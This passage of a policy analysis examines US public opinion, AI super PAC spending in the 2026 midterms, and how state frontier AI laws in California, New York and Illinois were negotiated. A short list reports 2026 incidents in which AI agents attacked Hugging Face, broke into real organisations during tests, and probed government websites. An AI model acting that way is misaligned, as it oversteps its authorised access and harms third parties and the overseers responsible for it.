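Some of the highest support for regulation comes from poll questions that mention no downsides. AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) reports that 81% of likely voters in states with competitive Senate races preferred "regulatory guardrails", while 6% preferred no regulation. The institute says it educates people about the urgent need for oversight of AI. Its question had no option for people who think existing rules are about right, the view of 26% of respondents in Annenberg's survey. "Guardrails" could also mean anything from a published safety plan to a licence.

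Neutral pollsters can have the same problem. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (May 2026) found that 80% of 1,002 registered voters would put protecting the public interest before promoting innovation, while 19% chose innovation. Respondents weren't told what they would lose if innovation came second.

Polls measure support for AI regulation better when they ask voters what they would give up for it. Between 3 and 7 April 2026, the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and America's lead over China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority chose stricter rules even if that meant potentially giving up the lead. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. A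 similar poll of 2,299 registered voters in March 2025 gave much the same result.

This weakens the claim that voters would abandon AI safety once China was mentioned. So does the October AP-NORC poll, in which about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. But people can want both, and in the March 2025 poll most voters also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress.

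Falling behind China is also a distant consequence, and respondents were told only that it was possible. A voter might feel differently about losing a useful product or a job. When the White House's pollster mentioned neighbours' jobs in 1971, support for shutting down polluters was 32 points lower than it had been without that mention. A comparable question about frontier AI would include a particular rule, such as a three-month wait for a licence, and identify who would lose money or access because of it.

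### What the incidents of 2026 changed

A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm or near-harm that draws public and political attention to a risk. It gives journalists a story, shows officials a weakness in the existing rules, and lets advocates who had been warning about the problem point to a real case. It can therefore move an issue up the political agenda without changing many people's minds.

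Between July and September 2026, the public learned of several incidents involving frontier models:

- On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. OpenAI's role became public later.
- On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.
- On 26 August OpenAI and two outside organisations published reports on the Hugging Face attack. Fortune reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.
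- In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites, and paused training of its latest models within hours, the Associated Press reported.

In Navigator's polls, attention to AI rose at about the same time. In December 2025, only 7% of people put AI among their top five priorities for the president and Congress. By August 2026, after both July disclosures, the figure was 11%. It reached 16% in September and 21% in early October. With samples of about 1,000 people, chance would rarely produce a rise of more than about 3 points, so these increases are probably real.

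Fear of catastrophe didn't rise in the same way. In October, 62% of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could endanger humankind's future, roughly the same share as in August 2025. Support for more regulation grew modestly in Navigator's polls, from 60% in December to 66% in October. The incidents may therefore have made an existing fear more prominent instead of frightening new people. Demand for rules was already high before the July attack. Annenberg's 65% figure is from the winter, and in the Fox News poll in May, 77% of voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.

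The timing does not prove that the incidents caused even the rise in attention. Most of that rise came after August, perhaps because the later disclosures mattered more or because people took time to absorb the first ones. But the election campaign was also reaching its height, with candidates talking constantly about data centres, and in September the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development. Any of these could have put AI on more people's lists.

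Anger about data centres had started growing earlier. Opposition in Annenberg's poll rose from 49% early in the year to 61% by the summer, according to PBS's *how data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. In Navigator's polls, the share of people who opposed a data centre in their own community rose from 32% in December to 58% in September. If some of those people chose "AI" from a list of priorities because of electricity bills, attention to AI would have risen even if no agent had escaped.

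A survey already under way on 16 July would provide a better test, because researchers could compare people who answered in the days just before Hugging Face's announcement with similar people who answered just after it. The campaign would have changed little in that time, so a sudden difference would be much easier to attribute to the news. This comparison would show only a short-term effect, however. The effect of a focusing event can fade within weeks, while an election or a vote in Congress may be months away.

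### Why a new law can reduce demand for another

Public demand for rules also depends on which rules people think they already have. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). People who feel cold want more heat, and stop asking for it once the room is warm. In the same way, they want more regulation when policy falls short of what they prefer, and less of it as policy catches up. In its simplest form:

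*D* = *W* − *P*

Here *W* is the strictness people want, *P* is the strictness of current policy, and *D* is their demand for more. On an invented scale from 0 to 100, suppose people want a strictness of 60 and current policy is at 20, so demand is 40. If a new law raises policy to 50, demand falls to 10, although nobody has become less afraid of AI. If another incident then raises the strictness people want to 80, demand rises to 30.

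On this model, demand for regulation can rise without an incident. An administration that opposes binding rules widens the gap between current policy and the stricter rules many people want, or at least reminds them of it. In the AP-NORC poll in October, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Some of the support for regulation in 2026 may therefore be a reaction to his position and could disappear under a president who promised strict rules.

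Voters respond to the policy they notice, and few of them follow the details. A mild law that politicians describe as historic could therefore reduce public demand for regulation almost as much as a strict one, and a voluntary pledge might too. Shortly before the Reuters/Ipsos survey in October, Trump announced that six leading companies had agreed to a set of voluntary safety principles. Even so, 57% of voters in that survey said his administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough or at all. There is no earlier result for the same question, so it is unclear whether the pledge reassured anyone.

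The Clean Air Act fits the model imperfectly, because public concern about pollution was still high in May 1971, months after the act passed. This suggests that a party can keep winning votes on an issue for some time after the first big law. It doesn't refute the model, however, since people can think a problem is important and also think the government is now dealing with it.

American frontier AI rules do not yet provide a fair test of the model. A pollster could ask New Yorkers and residents of a state without a frontier law the same question before and after New York's law takes effect in January 2027. If demand for regulation fell only in New York, that would support the model, though many New Yorkers may never hear of the law. A federal law could have a larger effect because national news would cover the bill. A candidate who campaigns on AI in 2028 may win more votes with the issue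 if Congress passes nothing than if it passes a mild law.

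## Campaign money against voter opinion

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but some of the industry's richest investors want less. Politicians have reasons to please both groups, because they need votes and they need money for the advertising that wins votes.

Denzau and Munger (1986) modelled this choice in *Legislators and Interest Groups*. The legislators in their model want to be re-elected and will supply policies in return for help. Organised groups want policies that make them richer. They can pay for campaigns but have no votes. Voters want policies close to their own preferences.

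To get a legislator to work for its policy, a group has to offer enough campaign help to make it worth her while. She needs less help if her committee seat or her skill lets her achieve more with the same effort, and more if her voters dislike the policy, because the group has to make up for the votes she would lose. Groups should therefore look for legislators whose voters don't care either way. Voters who do care get some protection even if they never organise, since a group would have to give their representative too much help to win her over.

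A group with money but no votes cannot move policy if voters are fully informed. Schroeder counts voters as fully informed when they know both what they want and whether a proposal would give it to them. On AI, many voters probably know only what they want. A voter who wants companies to test powerful models may not know whether a bill for "one national standard" would require tests or just cancel state safety laws.

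Even ignorant voters have some protection, according to Wikisum's *Denzau and Munger*, a set of graduate students' notes on the article. Legislators know that challengers and journalists gain by finding and publicising unpopular votes.

### A district with 200,000 voters

In a hypothetical district, 200,000 people vote. A super PAC advertises for legislators who support light-touch AI rules. It can't legally coordinate with its favoured candidate, but she can guess which vote would earn its support. Its advertisements would win her 4,000 votes, but 10% of the voters who learn that she voted for light-touch rules would turn against her.

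If *k* is the share of voters who know, she loses 200,000 × *k* × 10%, or 20,000*k* votes. When 5% know, she loses 1,000 votes and is still 3,000 ahead. When 20% know, she loses 4,000, which cancels the whole gain. At 40% she is 4,000 votes worse off than if she had opposed the light-touch rules and received no help. The money stops paying when:

*k* = *A* / (*N* × *t*)

Here *A* is the number of votes the advertising wins, *N* is the number of voters, and *t* is the share of informed voters who turn against her.

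The result depends heavily on *t*, which is small when people fear AI but vote on other things. If only 2% of informed voters turned against her, she would break even only if every voter in the district knew.

Campaign spending also has a larger effect in a small election. If 50,000 people vote in a primary and the advertising still wins 4,000 votes, it remains worthwhile until 80% of the voters know. Advertising might win even more votes in a primary, because voters can't choose between the candidates by party label. But primary voters tend to follow politics closely, which could raise both *k* and *t*.

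A rival group can pay to tell voters how the legislator voted. If this raises *k* from 5% to 30%, her gain of 3,000 votes becomes a loss of 2,000. The super PAC's own spending can also raise *k* if it makes the news. Once she has voted for the light-touch rules, if reports about her backers raise *k* by more than 20 percentage points, their support loses her more votes than it wins. She can't refuse that support, because a super PAC doesn't need her permission to advertise.

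### Why business prefers a quiet issue

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. He found that managers usually got the rules they wanted when the public paid little attention (a small *k* in the example), and that this advantage shrank when an issue became prominent.

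Culpepper thought managers owed their influence mainly to lobbying and to legislators' deference to their expertise, and much less to campaign donations. If the same is true of AI, election spending reflects only part of the industry's influence.

Data centres attract public attention because people can see them and candidates can state a position on them in a few words. Most details of frontier AI rules, such as the definition of a reportable incident, get little attention. Campaign money should therefore have more influence over those details than over data centres, even if the same voters are angry about both.

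### Two networks with opposite aims

Leading the Future, the larger network by funds raised, started in August 2025. It raised more than $125 million that year, according to Fox News. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) lists the network's main donors: the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who gave another $25 million.

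Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes the network's stated mission of opposing policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority", and the people who support those policies. The network wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It backs Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission.

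Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead the rival network, Public First. It wants stronger safeguards and has fought federal attempts to override state laws. The network supports Democratic candidates through Jobs and Democracy and Republicans through Defending Our Values. Scripps News reports that Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

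*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its gifts on elections, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. The restriction may matter less than it appears to, because if Anthropic's money pays for staff and public education, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Public First Action gave nearly $10 million in one quarter to a super PAC that spent heavily on a New York primary. HR NEWS (2026) notes that Leading the Future also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, which can run issue advertisements without naming its donors.

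Sledge's analysis of federal filings shows that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* puts Leading the Future's share at $27.4 million, which leaves about $23.3 million for Public First. By 26 October, both had spent much less on general-election races, with $7.4 million from Leading the Future and $1.1 million from Public First. Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

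Other totals are higher. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit says Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the midterms, while Public First claims to have spent more than $63 million. These figures probably include spending that the count of direct spending on congressional candidates leaves out, such as money for state races and issue advertisements. All of them date from before the election or the days just after it, so final filings may differ.

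The primary spending fits the model fairly well, because each advertisement has more influence when the electorate is small. The model also predicts that opposing groups will compete for the same legislators, those whose voters are indifferent. This happened in Oklahoma, where both networks spent money to support Kevin Hern, the front-runner in the Republican primary for a Senate seat.

But Leading the Future also supported Representative Jay Obernolte, who already wanted to displace state laws. If a group were only buying policy, it would have little reason to pay someone who agreed with it, unless a rival was trying to win him over. The network told Fox News that it wanted to support "proven legislative champions". Its aim, then, was partly to influence who sits in Congress and to show other legislators that it rewards its allies.

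### Advertisements that rarely mentioned AI

Most of the advertisements that journalists described before the summer were about subjects other than AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that American Mission promoted Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior". The advertisement referred to investing in technology to "defeat China" but didn't explicitly mention AI. Gober won his primary.

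Public First did the same. ArcaMax quotes an advertisement for Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, a Republican the group supported, that repeated President Trump's praise for her. Another advertisement, for Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat supported by Leading the Future, praised her for standing up to drug companies. AP found that advertising funded by the AI and cryptocurrency industries in Illinois's Democratic primaries focused on candidates' promises to fight Trump. The same industry's money could therefore promote both Trump's allies and his opponents, depending on the state.

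This makes sense for a group that wants light-touch rules, since an advertisement about drug prices can win votes without revealing how the candidate would vote on AI. It is more surprising from Public First, which should benefit if voters think about AI. Its strategists apparently expected other subjects to win more votes in those races, which is slight evidence that *e*, the votes a party gains by being stricter than its rival, was low in the spring of 2026.

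Candidates who won with either network's backing cannot easily claim a mandate on frontier AI, because many things other than AI can decide a vote. For example, someone who voted for Maloy because Trump liked her was not voting for stricter testing.

### The primary that Alex Bores lost

The networks spent the most on the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law. Leading the Future spent just over $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sataua reports that outside groups spent more than $40 million in total, making the race the most expensive House primary of the election.

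Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. With 85% of the vote counted, Lasher had 39.1% and Bores 35%, according to HR NEWS.

The AI networks together spent nearly twice as much for Bores as against him, although Leading the Future often gets the credit for his defeat. A super PAC backed by former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on Lasher, who also had the support of Governor Kathy Hochul and the retiring congressman. With Bloomberg's money added to Leading the Future's, the two sides spent roughly the same amount.

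The attacks could still have decided the race, since Lasher won by about 4 points and moving about 2% of voters from Bores to him would have been enough. They could also have helped Bores, as many observers thought, by letting him run as an opponent of the AI industry. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that AI money made the technology a more visible issue for voters. Nobody can tell from one result which effect was larger.

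The result did little to change how the district's representative will vote on AI. According to WYSU (2026), Lasher co-sponsored the same state law but did not attract the same attacks. He also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future spent $8 million without electing an opponent of frontier rules, if that was its goal.

According to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office, Leading the Future opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stricter RAISE Act than the one that became law. Hochul had persuaded legislators to weaken the reporting duties and penalties, and the network then supported the final version. On this account, it was willing to accept a mild law but wanted to punish Bores for seeking a strict one. Bores said his opponents had "decided to make an example out of this race".

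### The races in November

Sataua lists the closest races in which the AI groups backed a candidate. The vote shares are early counts, and the spending is rounded.

| Race | AI groups' spending | Early result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican), from American Mission and an allied super PAC | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Nebraska, Senate | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican), from Public First's network | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
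| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat), from Leading the Future's network; $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican), from Public First's | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican), from Leading the Future's network | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina, 1st District | More than $500,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican), from Leading the Future's network | Lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |

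In the Florida race, the network that wants lighter rules supported the Democrat, and the network that wants stricter ones supported the Republican, so pro-regulation money does not always go to Democrats.

The industry spent more on the South Carolina race than on any other competitive general election. Graham had joined the Senate only in July, after her brother, Lindsey Graham, died. In an August debate she said, "We need to build data centers." Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, began calling her "Data Center Darline" and set up a website with that name (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*).

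A group supporting Andrews then ran an advertisement claiming that data centres were paying for Graham's campaign to avoid regulation. In Denzau and Munger's model, this kind of exposure protects voters. Andrews's side told them about the senator's position and used the donations as evidence. A late October poll had the two candidates tied at 48%.

But the money may not have caused Graham's problems, because much of it arrived after they began. Miller and colleagues report that Building the Future, the allied super PAC, backed her in the final weeks as the seat looked increasingly at risk. When donors try to rescue weak candidates, comparing candidates who received money with those who didn't can make the money look harmful.

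The best-known winners backed by Public First were Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, both of whom had written major state AI laws. Public First transferred $3 million to a committee that supported Wiener, according to UA.News. Rutinel made his support for AI regulation central to his campaign. He won Colorado's 8th District, where a Republican had won by less than one point in 2024, so a modest national shift towards Democrats could have been enough to elect him.

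Whatever won them their seats, both men will bring to Congress detailed knowledge of how these laws work. That knowledge could affect frontier AI rules more than an ordinary vote would, since few members could draft an audit requirement or spot a weak definition of an incident.

### Why a winning record doesn't measure influence

After the election, NDTV Profit reported that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future had won (85%), with two races still undecided, compared with 10 of Public First's 17 (59%). The difference mostly reflects which candidates each group chose to back, so it is weak evidence that the industry's money was more effective.

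Suppose a group backs 40 candidates in safe seats, each with a 95% chance of winning, and eight in close races, each with a 40% chance. It should expect about 41 winners without spending anything. A group that backs five candidates with a 90% chance and 12 with a 45% chance should expect about 10. These probabilities are invented, but they show that both records are possible even if neither network changed any result.

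Leading the Future chose many safe candidates. Before the primaries in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma, it announced $2 million for Trump-endorsed Senate candidates, including the front-runners in Louisiana and Oklahoma. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites WIRED's finding that the network's riskiest candidates mostly lost, while most of its money went to likely winners. The network's record also counts only the candidates it supported, so it leaves out its largest expense, which was spent opposing Bores.

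Even a seat that looks safe can become competitive. Flint lost his Montana district by nearly 6 points, though Fox News had described it as reliably Republican in April. Guardrails Alliance, a third group that wants strict AI rules, had spent more than $1 million against him and could claim his defeat as a success, but Republicans were losing across the country, so he may have lost without that spending.

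A general swing against Republicans could explain many of the losses that campaigners attribute to anger about AI. The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes that the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Other large donors also did badly. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, including $205 million on a losing Senate race in Texas. The cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million trying to defeat Sherrod Brown in Ohio, but he won.

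Public First did better with the Democrats it supported than with the Republicans, several of whom lost. We can't infer much from this about whether AI safety appeals to Republican voters, because most Republicans in close races were struggling.

South Carolina shows how one might separate these effects. Trump won the state by 18 points in 2024 and Graham lost by about 4, a shift of 22 points. If Republicans in similar states with no AI money did 20 points worse than Trump had, the most natural estimate of the combined effect of AI money and the attacks on it would be the remaining 2 points, too few to have decided the race. If they did only 10 points worse, the estimate would rise to 12 points, although Graham's inexperience and Andrews's skill as a candidate could also explain some of that gap.

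### Legislators whom nobody attacked

Campaign money can also influence politicians when none of it is spent for or against them. Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that built a large fund to reward allies and punish opponents in both parties. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, told WIRED that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers out of "sticking their necks out" on AI safety.

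A legislator might believe that sponsoring a strict bill brings a 10% risk of a super PAC spending $8 million against her, and that this spending would reduce her chance of re-election by 20 percentage points. Her expected loss from the risk is 2 points. If few voters would notice the bill, sponsoring it might improve her chances by only 1 point, so she would drop it. The super PAC would have blocked a strict proposal without spending anything on her race, and its influence would not be visible in election results.

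Leading the Future may therefore have been quiet in the autumn because its threats had worked, or because its strategists thought its support had become harmful. Most of the evidence favours the second explanation. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected to the attacks on Bores, according to NDTV Profit. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. However, this evidence does not show how many state legislators had already dropped a bill. The network ended the election with just over $20 million.

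Groups that want stricter rules can also threaten legislators. Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million on campaigns against Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, who lost. A legislator who thinks an audit requirement is badly designed might now vote for it to avoid a similar campaign. The objection that Leading the Future's threats discourage honest votes applies here too, even for people who prefer the resulting law.

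Comparing legislators' behaviour before and after the attacks on Bores could help reveal intimidation. If members with small majorities stopped sponsoring strict AI bills while members with large ones continued, fear of a well-funded opponent would be a likely reason. Interviews with legislative staff could also help, since staff may know why a bill was never introduced.

Candidates don't always adopt the positions of the groups that support them either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, among the Democrats the network helped most, wants "federal guardrails". Jimmy Panetta of California, whom the network also supported, has stressed innovation and competitiveness, which is closer to its position. Panetta may have held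 that view before he received help, just as Public First's winners may already have wanted stricter rules.

The networks' money is more likely to stop federal laws than to pass them, because an opponent needs to win at only one stage. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". The 60-vote requirement helps his network resist a strict federal law, but also helps Public First resist a law that overrides the states. For now a stalemate suits Public First better, although Carson has said he could accept federal preemption as part of a comprehensive national law.

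## How frontier AI bills changed in state legislatures

Most of the AI networks' reported campaign money went to congressional races, but state legislators wrote the existing frontier AI laws. California, New York and Illinois passed theirs while Democrats held the governor's office and both legislative chambers. This is the main problem for the party-competition account, because Republicans in these states could neither pass nor block a bill. Bargaining over strictness was mostly among Democratic legislators and governors, developers, and advocacy groups.

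### A veto and a narrower bill in California

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), it would have required developers to submit safety plans to the attorney general, who could hold them liable if a model they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill would also have required developers to be able to turn those models off. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen their work.

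Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports an Assembly vote of 41 to 9, which may be an early count because members can add their votes later. Companies posed more serious opposition than legislators did. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it.

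In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting. Near the start of the message, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

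A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which, like SB 1047, covers only very large models, regardless of where people use them. It left out SB 1047's liability for harm, shutdown requirement and board. The new law kept the coverage he had criticised and dropped burdens he had mentioned only in general terms, which suggests that he cared more about the burdens than his veto message implied. A more generous reading is that poorly aimed coverage does less damage in a mild law than in a strict one, and SB 53's yearly review of its definitions partly meets his demand for a law that could adapt.

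Wiener also took a different approach to passing the second bill, SB 53. *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) reports that he appealed directly to the major developers, worked with the governor's office and built the bill around a report that Newsom had commissioned from AI experts. Anthropic endorsed it late in the session. The article says that OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose the bill, whereas Constantin reports that OpenAI was against it. OpenAI had argued for national rules instead of state ones, and journalists may differ over whether that counts as opposing a particular bill. After the signing, an OpenAI spokesperson called the law "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" if the state implemented it correctly, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

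Wiener gave up most of the provisions that made SB 1047 strict, and he had good reason to, because the governor could veto the bill. Republicans played no comparable part in these changes.

### How New York's governor rewrote the RAISE Act

New York's governor has more control over a bill's final text than California's governor does. MultiState's *New York's AI safety bill faces uncertain fate* explains that legislators traditionally don't send the governor a bill until she asks for it, and she can wait until the end of the year to ask for a controversial one. She can also negotiate "chapter amendments", changes that the legislature agrees to pass after she signs the original bill.

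New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill would have barred companies from releasing unsafe models, and it determined which developers to cover by the computing cost of their models. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a complete rewrite that followed SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, found this version too weak to accept, and for a time neither side would compromise. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry.

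In the final agreement, legislators gave up the ban on unsafe releases and accepted SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. The threshold leaves out developers that have raised large sums from investors but earn little, as well as some lower-revenue Chinese companies. Maximum penalties fell by 90%, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

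The legislators won several things back. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened. Hochul had offered California's 15 days and would have required a report only once an incident had definitely occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. A safety plan must also describe in detail how the company will "handle" its risks, where Hochul's text had asked how it would "approach" them. The change makes it easier to accuse a company of failing to do what it promised. Bores said the deal proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

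Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 on the basis of this agreement, according to her approval memorandum, cited in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In the memorandum, she also promised developers that if an unaffiliated company had modified their model, their incident report could describe the limits of what they knew.

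The New York Senate passed the amendments 58–1 in January 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. Democrats hold about two-thirds of the seats, so most Republicans must have voted yes. But the amendments weakened a law that Hochul had already signed, and rejecting them would have left the stricter text in place. Legislators who preferred that text presumably honored their deal with Hochul because they would have to bargain with her again on other bills.

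### How Illinois added an audit

Illinois moved much faster. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed the first amendment to a dormant business bill on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed the amended bill 52–5 ten days later, and the House passed it 110–0 on 27 May. Democrats hold 40 of the 59 Senate seats and 78 of the 118 House seats, so at least 12 Republican senators and 32 Republican representatives voted for it.

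Edly-Allen had first sponsored the Senate version of House Bill 4705, a stricter bill by Representative Daniel Didech that also required child-protection plans for chatbots. *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) reports that she switched to SB 315 because of "recommendations and red lines" in negotiations with the main interested groups. Anthropic had supported the stricter bill, and both Anthropic and OpenAI supported SB 315. OpenAI said it was helping to create "a de facto nationwide approach" alongside the laws in California and New York.

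The yearly audit went furthest beyond those laws, and other companies objected to it. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called it an expensive requirement for companies with few or no lawyers (Schweikert (2026), in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). Most start-ups earn far less than the $500 million at which the requirement would apply, but Kudon argued that successful ones could soon reach it. He also said the audit broke a principle that three states would all follow "the same framework" in the first year of frontier legislation.

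The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from working as an auditor. Amendments then required auditors to have relevant competence and specified what an audit must include. These changes drew on requests from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and Secure AI, a nonprofit that wants stronger regulation. Curran may have meant to discredit the audit, but his criticism probably helped make it more rigorous. Capitol News Illinois reported that Didech kept the requirement in the House after legislative staff and an AI working group looked into whether enough firms could do the work.

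Supporters also made concessions. The amendments moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that people could not bring their own lawsuits under the law. The final text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also sets 2028 as the start of the duty to publish a safety plan.

An auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor unredacted documents, though it can forbid copying and restrict note-taking. It must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own safety plan, but does not decide whether the plan is good enough, so a developer whose plan makes modest promises could pass easily.

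| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act as passed (2025) | RAISE Act as amended (2026) | SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Largest, most expensive models, and suppliers of computing power to train them | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Threshold based on computing cost | Revenue threshold as in SB 53 | Same thresholds as SB 53 |
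| Main duties | Safety plans submitted to the state | Published plans and model reports; incident reports in 15 days | Safety plans; incident reports in 72 hours | Close to SB 53, with more detailed plans; incident reports in 72 hours | Close to SB 53; incident reports in 72 hours; yearly audits from 2028 |
| Power to stop a model | Developer must be able to shut it down | None | Ban on releasing unsafe models | None | None, though developers must register |
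| Liability and penalties | Liability for harm or imminent threats | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $10 million, then $30 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; no private lawsuits |
| Enforcement | Attorney general and a new board | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office | Attorney general, with reports to the emergency agency |

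From January 2027, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. This registration rule is a little like a licence, but the law sets no safety test for registration, and the statement mostly identifies the company's owners, offices and contacts. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

### What a governor can gain or lose

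A small bargaining model explains much of this without any party rivalry. On an invented scale of strictness where 0 means no law, legislators want 70, the governor wants 30, and each side prefers laws closer to its own number. The governor prefers any law below 60 to none, since 60 is as far from 30 as 0 is. If legislators send her a single final text, they should aim just below 60, because she would veto 70. But if the governor makes the final offer, she can offer 30, and legislators will accept because 30 is closer to 70 than 0 is.

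In 2024, California's legislators passed a stricter bill than Governor Newsom would sign, and his veto delayed legislation by a year. They could not be sure how strict a bill he would accept, so they had reason to settle for a much weaker one in 2025. New York's Governor Hochul came closer to making a final offer, but the resulting law was somewhat stricter than her proposal. Legislators could threaten to reject her changes, leaving her to veto a popular bill the year before she faced re-election.

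In this model the result depends heavily on what the governor wants, and party competition could still affect that. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* notes in a caption that Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, is a potential presidential candidate, and many people expect Newsom to run too. A governor who runs for president needs an achievement that primary voters in other states will recognise, as well as donors, some of whom have made their money in technology.

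Newsom's record is reasonably consistent with political ambition. He vetoed a strict bill when few voters were thinking about AI, signed a mild one a year later, and proposed an emergency shutdown power after the November 2026 elections. However, he had said in 2024 that rules should follow evidence, and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face provided some. Ambition and new evidence could each explain his change of position, so his record doesn't show which mattered more.

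Democrats also used these laws to set themselves apart from the Republican administration in Washington. Hochul wrote that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI". She had signed the RAISE Act a week after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. National party rivalry gave her a reason to sign an AI law, but she still cut the penalties and the release ban. Voters who couldn't tell the original bill from the weakened one would have given her credit for either.

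Governors may also worry that companies will leave. Newsom's remark about the 32 companies suggests that he did, and California has far more jobs and tax revenue to lose than Illinois, which could help explain why Illinois went further. But moving offices wouldn't exempt a developer from Illinois's registration rule, which also applies to anyone who deploys a frontier model in the state. The threat to leave is therefore less effective against a rule on products sold in a state than against, for example, a tax on offices. New York's bill also became much weaker, although most leading developers have their headquarters elsewhere, so the fear of losing them is at best part of the explanation.

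### The Republican bill in Utah

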